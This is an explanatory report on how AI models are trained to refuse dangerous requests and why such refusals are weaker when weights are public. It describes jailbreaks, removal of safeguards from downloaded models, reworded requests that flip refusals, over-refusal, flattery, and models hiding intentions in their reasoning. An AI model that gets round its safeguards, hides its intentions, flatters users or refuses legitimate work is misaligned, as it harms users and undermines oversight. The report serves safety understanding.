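# Refusal safeguards in open AI models and the cybersecurity case for them

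## What is a refusal safeguard, and what changes when weights are public?

A refusal safeguard leads an AI model to decline all or part of a request for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most large developers build these safeguards into their chatbots and coding agents. Some also publish models that anyone can download and run on machines the developer does not control.

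A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

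### Two requests, two routes

Suppose one user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Another supplies part of a widely used program, points to a flaw in it, and asks for an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to gain control of a system or access to its data. Very few people have a legitimate reason to make the first request. But security staff write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and to check that a repair works, while criminals write them to break in. The exploit request is therefore dual-use, meaning that its answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and both kinds of user can word it identically.

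On a closed service, both requests go to the developer's servers. A classifier, a separate program that looks for dangerous content, may screen the text before it reaches the model. The model may refuse, and another classifier may check any answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also review suspicious accounts and close them. The nerve agent request will probably fail at one of these points, even if the user rewrites it as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

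The exploit request requires more judgement, but the developer can consider more than its wording. It can check the account's history, ask for proof of identity, or offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic offered trusted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

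With a downloaded model, neither request leaves the user's own computer or rented server. The only safeguard against the nerve agent question is whatever refusal the developer trained into the weights. If the model declines, nobody else learns of the attempt, and there is no account to close. The safeguard is weaker still for the exploit request, because the only evidence of who is asking and why is what the user says. A developer who wants the model to refuse criminals must base a refusal rule on the text alone, and the same rule will apply to the security engineer.

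### Protections in the weights and protections around them

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates advanced models, distinguishes two levels of safeguards in its tests. Model-level safeguards, such as learned refusals, are part of the weights, so they are included in every copy. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model, on the machines of whoever hosts it.

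CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. It compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed American models. For the skill tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that blocked answers would not lower the scores. For the safeguard tests, it used closed models as the general public gets them, with the developers' classifiers running.

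CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It added no system-level protection, because a person who hosts the model privately would have none. It warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI left learned refusals active in every model and tested no copies with them removed. Its safeguard results therefore describe GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, which is the best case for the safeguard.

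A company that hosts an open-weight model can choose to add system-level protection. Z.ai said that for GLM-5.3, the successor model, it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training carries over when the weights are released. Developers can publish a filter alongside a model, and a business that wants to keep its own customers out of trouble may well use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off.

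| Protection | Closed service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | Active | Active as released, but the user can alter the weights |
| Dangerous skill or knowledge kept out of the model | Active | Active as released, though further training may restore it |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The developer runs them on all traffic | Only if the person hosting the copy wants them |
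| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | None by the developer |
| Identity checks, trusted access, account bans | Yes | None |
| Repair after release | The developer changes the model for everyone | Reaches only users who choose to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | Yes | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies keep working |

Keeping a skill out of a model differs from training it to refuse, although both the missing skill and the refusal depend on the weights. A model without the skill tries the task and fails, while a refusing model could do the task but declines. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has partly taken the first approach. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said in October it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish.

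### Why a developer cannot monitor, patch or recall a copy

Developers can monitor how a model is used only when requests pass through their machines. Once a user runs the weights elsewhere, the developer receives no record of the prompts or the model's answers, so it cannot notice patterns of misuse or learn which jailbreaks work.

Public weights are also harder to patch than ordinary software. The developer can train and publish a corrected model, but the old weights still work, and people who prefer the old behaviour may keep using them. The developer can't recall the old weights either, because removing the files from a website only stops downloads from that site. People who already have copies can upload them elsewhere.

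Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight one. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record as having more than three million downloads a month. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been deliberately removed.

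The same permanence is part of what makes open weights attractive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, describes both the drawbacks and the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI says open models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. Users can also keep their data at home, adapt the model to a particular job, and study its internals for safety research. A developer that kept the power to recall a model would probably take away some of these benefits.

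A developer's last real chance to act is before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to release the weights. Z.ai temporarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving this reason.

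### How far open models trail in cyber skill

A refusal matters only if the model could have done the harmful thing. For cyberattacks, this capability is usually measured by how many months open models take to match the best closed models. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, and also on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web security, with difficulty ranging from what a technically minded beginner could manage to what would take a specialist with ten years' experience. It also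 tested them in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a many-step attack without help. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack long-term planning rather than hacking skill. The ranges also had no active defenders, so none of these scores translates directly into success against a well-guarded company.

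Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 16 October 2026) placed it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

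The two estimates measure the gap differently, so they should not be read as showing that it narrowed to 4 months and then widened again. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks. This choice can change the result by a month. In a comparison of general skill, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November, the day its weights appeared, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

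The mix of tests matters at least as much. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one scale with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ, each task *j* gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, then looks for the closed model whose ability is closest. By this method, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skill, about four months behind. The formula uses one number for a model's whole ability, but the ranking of models can change from test to test. On ExploitBench, where models build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led with 71 per cent to Mythos Preview's 66. An index that gave more weight to puzzles would rank the leading closed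 models differently and change the estimate of how far behind the open model is.

The results also depend on the test budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study by Lyptus Research that put open models about 5.7 months behind. Lyptus rates a model by how long a human expert would take to do the hardest tasks the model can manage. When the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (fragments of text) per task instead of two million, its rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

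A model's general skill is a poor guide to its cyber skill, which can be stronger or weaker than expected. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months across all subjects in the first part of 2026, less than the lag it later found in cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged about six months overall but four in cyber. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open models on Raschka's general measure, but Moonshot says it reduced the model's hacking ability.

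A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in capability, because progress comes in jumps. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's result. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

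AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same kind of jump in capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close to both on Epoch's index. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of its developer, Z.ai, judge that the model can build complete exploits on its own. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it fell short of the results for the leading closed models.

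These comparisons probably overstate how useful the closed models are to an attacker. CAISI tested them with system-level safeguards off, but ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. A criminal without trusted access must choose between a stronger model that may block the work and a somewhat weaker one that runs in private. The weaker one is already useful. Lee and colleagues report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

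## How is a refusal trained into a model?

Developers train a language model to refuse during post-training, the stage in which they teach it how to behave and how to do tasks. In the earlier stage, pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a passage about nerve agents as readily as one about gardening.

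Most large developers write down what the model should refuse, collect example requests, train the model to imitate good answers, and then reward better answers over worse ones. Since 2024 some have also trained models to reason about the written rules before answering. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed written policy as the usual starting point. Developers derive the training examples from this policy, so a badly drawn rule is likely to show up in the finished model.

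### Writing the policy

A refusal policy has to define which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified policy used in experiments at OpenAI. It covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, each divided into narrower categories. Some categories call for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Others call for a soft refusal. For example, if someone asks about methods of self-harm, the model should respond with empathy and acknowledge their distress but give no methods. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying messages as hateful or harmless.

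Anthropic publishes its policy as *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which anyone can reuse for free, including rival developers. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution relies more on principles and less on rigid rules than before, but keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on help with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document in training to generate examples and to rank the model's answers.

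The exact test in a policy affects which requests a model refuses. OpenAI's older rule on criminal advice required the model to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes its replacement, which is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Under the new rule, the model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it refuses a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general.

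### Training on example answers

The developer next collects requests and pairs each one with an answer that follows the policy. For example, a question about how to make a nerve agent would be paired with a short refusal, and a question about how nerve agents affect the body with an ordinary explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of these answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the data set is far smaller and the developer has chosen every answer in it.

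People can write these answers by hand, but this is slow. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way for a model to write its own. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its response, and it replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they tell it to rewrite the response, it advises against the hacking.

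Bai and colleagues repeat the critique and the rewrite several times. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a short list in plain English, which they call a constitution. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the original requests and final rewrites, without the steps in between, so that it learns to give the revised answer straight away.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to copy, but it never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad. It also requires a person or model to write the good answers, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

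### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons. Researchers introduced the basic method in 2017, and it became the standard way to train chatbots. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the chatbot writes pairs of answers to the same request, people choose the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. In the third, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

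The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

CAISI uses this same S-shaped curve to compare a model's ability with the difficulty of a task. The chance is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the gap between them grows.

The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it was trained on. If reinforcement learning uses the score alone, the chatbot may drift towards strange text that happens to score well, or give one safe, high-scoring answer to everything. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers diverge from those of the model it started as.

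Human judgements bring their own problems. Bai and colleagues say RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels, and that it is hard to tell what rules so many labels imply. Their earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries.

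Constitutional AI replaces part of the human feedback. After the rewriting stage, a model chooses which of two answers to a harmful request better fits a constitutional principle. The method trains a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then proceeds as in RLHF. It used only about ten principles and no human labels for harm. People therefore write principles instead of judging answers for harm, but the method relies heavily on the judging model's interpretation, especially if a principle is little more specific than "choose the less harmful response".

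Mu and colleagues wanted tighter control than that. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, says the model cannot comply, criticises the user, or actually provides some of what the user asked for. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. For a request that the policy says to refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks at the top, a refusal with a lecture ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks at the bottom. The total reward for an answer is

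R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a number from the grader, and each w is a weight that sets how much that number counts. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements and refit the weights without collecting thousands of new human comparisons.

This approach needs a good grader. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on 518 answers they had labelled by hand. The smallest was right 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, their method scored 97.1 with the largest grader, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training only for helpfulness. The human labels had evidently made the model so cautious that it lost more in usefulness than it gained in safety.

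### The preference loss, worked through

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers. For a request that the model should refuse, the preferred answer is the refusal and the rejected one is the harmful answer. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

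L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) − log(π(h|x) / π₀(h|x)) ] ).

- x is the user's request, r is the refusal and h is the harmful answer.
- π(r|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the refusal, and π(h|x) is the probability it gives to the harmful answer.
- π₀ gives the same probabilities for the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
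- Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio. It is zero if training has not changed the probability of that answer, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference model to reach the same loss.
- σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. All the logarithms are natural ones.

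In an example with β = 0.1, the model and its reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are zero. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.693.

Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer. The refusal is about 7.4 times as likely as it was, because e² ≈ 7.4, and the harmful answer is about one twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to −log 0.622 = 0.474.

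Each pair's training step is also scaled by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.378. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore change its weights less than pairs it ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this scaling, the model's output could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the refusal would have become less likely. The formula has no term for harm, so what the model learns to refuse depends entirely on the pairs. The developer can use the same formula to teach the model to answer harmless requests by making the helpful answer the preferred one and the refusal the rejected one.

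### Training a model to reason about the rules

All these methods train the model on thousands of examples that reflect the policy, but never on the policy itself, so the model has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, attributes some failures of earlier safety training to this. It also notes that ordinary chat models had to respond immediately, without time to think through difficult cases.

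OpenAI's o-series models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Deliberative alignment trains such a model to recall the relevant policy and apply it in its chain of thought. Guan and colleagues carry out this training in four steps.

1. They train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model a request together with the policy text for that type of request, and have it write its reasoning and an answer. A grader that can see the policy discards poor results.
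3. They delete the policy text from the examples that remain and fine-tune the model on them. The model must now produce reasoning that refers to the policy without having the policy in front of it, so it has to learn what the policy contains.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that can see the policy.

In a published example, a user disguises a request for a way to hide payments from the police. In its chain of thought, the model identifies the actual request, notes the attempt to trick it, and reviews the policy on helping with crimes. It then refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, the first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Earlier methods often improved one of these but worsened the other.

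Outside researchers have since built public versions. OpenAI had not supplied a policy or data set that others could use, so *STAR-1* (2025) wrote rules for eight categories of harm, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It used those rules to generate reasoning and answers, then reduced the training set to about 1,000 examples. Such a small set can change how a model responds, but it can hardly teach the model much new science or programming.

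A model can learn from reasoning that a different model wrote. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes experiments in which a stronger teacher model writes examples for a weaker one. Larger teachers generally gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, so the choice of teacher affects how safe the examples are.

Developers do not always train refusals this carefully when they make a small model from a large one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares four open models. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, went through a round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 requests labelled safe or unsafe. The smaller models trained on R1's output have no documented safety training of their own. Any refusals they learned probably came from R1's answers.

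### What developers use now

Yuan and colleagues describe the typical sequence in 2025 as supervised fine-tuning followed by either RLHF or DPO. Elements of human feedback and constitutional AI remain, although models now do much of the writing and grading. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models, and starting with GPT-5, released in August 2025, it changed what the last stage rewards.

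The new method, safe completion, judges the answer more than the request. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the answer keeps to the policy and another scores how much it helps the user, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

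reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a detailed set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a general explanation with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This encourages the model to provide something useful that is also safe, whereas a grader that checks only for a correct refusal would not.

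Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. In automated grading, however, it gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests for illegal help. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor.

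OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure. OpenAI has also added training against jailbreaks, in which other models write adversarial prompts and Astra is trained to resist them. To check that Astra could resist more than the attackers it had trained against, OpenAI took half of its test prompts from an attacker model kept out of training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI tends to build such tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. These learned refusals are only one layer of protection on OpenAI's service, which also runs classifiers around the model.

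### Look-alikes and the boundary

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests because of their wording rather than the harm they could cause. Suppose every harmful request in a training set is about hacking and every harmless one is about cooking. The model could score perfectly by refusing whenever it saw the word "exploit", and would then refuse a lecturer who wanted the word explained. Training strengthens whatever features separate the examples, whether or not the developer intended them, and wording is often the easiest to use.

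Developers deal with this by collecting harmful and harmless requests that share most of their words. Linder and colleagues give a series of requests that could serve this purpose, all about a private codebase. The first asks the model to find syntax errors, and the second asks it to look for common security flaws. The third asks for an exploit for each flaw as well, and the last also tells the model to find vulnerable targets online and attack them.

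A developer might decide that the model should do the first two and refuse the last. Preference pairs would then rank the security review above a refusal for the second request, and a refusal above the attack for the last. Both requests mention the code and its security flaws, so the model can't use those words to decide which to refuse. To reduce the loss on both pairs, it has to respond to the instruction to attack someone, which appears only in the last request. The developer's policy has to specify whether the third request should be treated like the second or the last, because training data can't settle that for the developer.

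Mu and colleagues included such boundary cases, along with plainly harmless requests, in the 6,700 conversations they used for reinforcement learning, to limit over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. But a training set can cover only a small share of the ways to phrase a request. When a request is unlike the training examples, the model may refuse or comply based on its wording.

Yuan and colleagues show this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance in two ways. One version read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full. The other began by asking how to light the material, and o3 refused. In its chain of thought for the second version, o3 cited the policy on weapons, but in the published reasoning for the first, it treated the request as a calculation. OpenAI had trained o3 with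 deliberative alignment, but knowing the policy was evidently not enough without recognising that it applied.

Linder and colleagues found the same weakness in cybersecurity. They gave three leading models two requests to collect files of passwords from a company's cloud storage and delete the logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a policy should be based on a request's technical content and not its stated purpose, since an attacker can state any purpose. They propose five considerations: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

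Judging only the content would make the model's decisions more consistent, but it would ignore the user's stated aim, which is sometimes a useful clue. OpenAI's policy still requires its models to refuse a user who openly states a harmful aim.

### What a refusal is inside the network

As a model processes a request, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study how these numbers relate to what the model does. They often look for directions, which are patterns of change across the whole list that correspond to a particular concept or behaviour. For example, one direction might track whether a text is in French.

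*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the model's internal activations largely controlled whether it refused. The same direction was involved in refusing many kinds of harmful request. Later researchers have found several directions that contribute to refusal, so the single-direction account is probably too simple. The finding still suggests that post-training adds a compact mechanism for refusing rather than rewriting what the model knows about chemistry or software.

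The order of training points to the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues started with a model that already helped with harmful requests, then trained it to decline them. Deliberative alignment also starts with a model that has had no safety training. In both cases, the model had the knowledge before it was trained to refuse, so o3 had the information both when it answered one version of the pyrotechnics question and when it refused the other.

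OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk. The same weights can therefore give an engineer with a good record and a flagged user different answers to the same question, even though the model has the same knowledge in both cases.

Refusal and knowledge may not be completely separate, since a model needs some knowledge of chemistry to recognise a request for a nerve agent and refuse it. Refusals that depend on a long chain of reasoning may also involve more of the network than a simple apology does. But a model needs far less knowledge to recognise a dangerous request than to fulfil it, and refusal training makes the model less likely to use that further knowledge without pushing it to forget it.

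### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to limit the dangerous knowledge a model learns. Before training begins, the developer searches the collected text for material that teaches a dangerous skill and removes it. A model that isn't trained on detailed accounts of how to make a pathogen more dangerous should be worse at explaining how. Refusal training can then teach the model to decline requests for any dangerous knowledge it still learns.

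The timing matters because, as Casper and colleagues explain, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards. Filtering the pretraining data is difficult, however. Reading trillions of tokens with a large model would cost too much, so a developer can run a quick check on every document and a more careful one on those that look suspicious. Casper and colleagues cite a multi-stage filter that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

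Several teams have used filtering to substantially cut models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics. It doesn't reliably change tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or produces abusive language, so those still need post-training. A model could also work out some dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, and researchers can't yet predict when that will happen.

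Filtering is especially hard in cybersecurity because the same textbooks, bug reports and code teach both attack and defence. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's offensive hacking without damaging its defensive skill. A developer could remove much of the material on exploits, but the resulting model would probably be worse at security and perhaps at programming in general.

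### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse

OpenAI combined data filtering with refusal training in its two gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. The models have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the safeguards in the order OpenAI added them.

OpenAI pretrained both models on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It first removed some harmful material with filters it had built for GPT-4o. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and OpenAI was particularly concerned with dangerous biology. OpenAI does not say in the card how much text the filters removed. Casper and colleagues cite later research which found that gpt-oss's filtering was ineffective, though filtering had worked better for other models. They suggest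 that success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish.

In post-training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning similar to o3's to teach the gpt-oss models to reason and use tools. It used deliberative alignment to teach them to resist jailbreaks and refuse a wide range of requests, including those for help with crimes. Their refusals therefore closely resemble those of OpenAI's closed models of the time. They predate safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 later the same month.

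OpenAI also trained the models to prioritize conflicting instructions by their source. The system message, written by whoever runs the model, outranks the app developer's message, which outranks the user's. This lets a company that hosts gpt-oss set rules that its customers should not be able to override. It does not protect against a person who runs a private copy, because that person also writes the system message.

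OpenAI did not directly train the models to keep their chain of thought free of objectionable content, because its research had found that a model trained this way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Developers can therefore monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. But it may contain material that OpenAI's policies would not allow in an answer, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

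OpenAI expected that some people would train the refusals out of gpt-oss. Before release, it made its own altered versions to see how dangerous they could become, and *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) says the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI also filtered the training data, so if a user defeats the refusal to a question about a biological weapon, the model may still lack some of the relevant information. The filters that OpenAI names do not cover hacking, so the learned refusal is the main safeguard in the weights against exploit requests.

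## What have closed systems long done to refuse dangerous requests?

Developers of closed models have restricted dangerous uses since 2020, when the models could do little to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The earliest protections were rules and filters outside the model. Training models to refuse became common in 2022. Since 2025, developers have added much stronger protections outside the model, first against biological and chemical weapons and then against hacking.

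### Early safeguards, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers through a programming interface in June 2020. GPT-3 had not been trained to refuse requests, so OpenAI relied on usage rules. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deliberate deception, and it reviewed apps before developers could release them to the public. It also supplied a content filter, a separate model that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, so apps could withhold the worst output.

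OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests before releasing it on 30 November 2022. It also ran a filter that could warn users or block some unsafe text. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement that ChatGPT would still sometimes follow harmful instructions. Anthropic released its first Claude on 14 March 2023, after training it to refuse such requests with the constitutional method it had published three months earlier.

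OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, with a technical report and a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model. It also added "rule-based reward models", copies of GPT-4 that read a request, an answer and a human-written rubric, then sorted the answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, disallowed content, or a safe and helpful reply. GPT-4 earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

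According to the technical report, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policy 29 per cent more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how often GPT-4 still gave a harmful answer. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that jailbreaks still worked and recommended monitoring for abuse as well. According to the system card, GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at building exploits for them.

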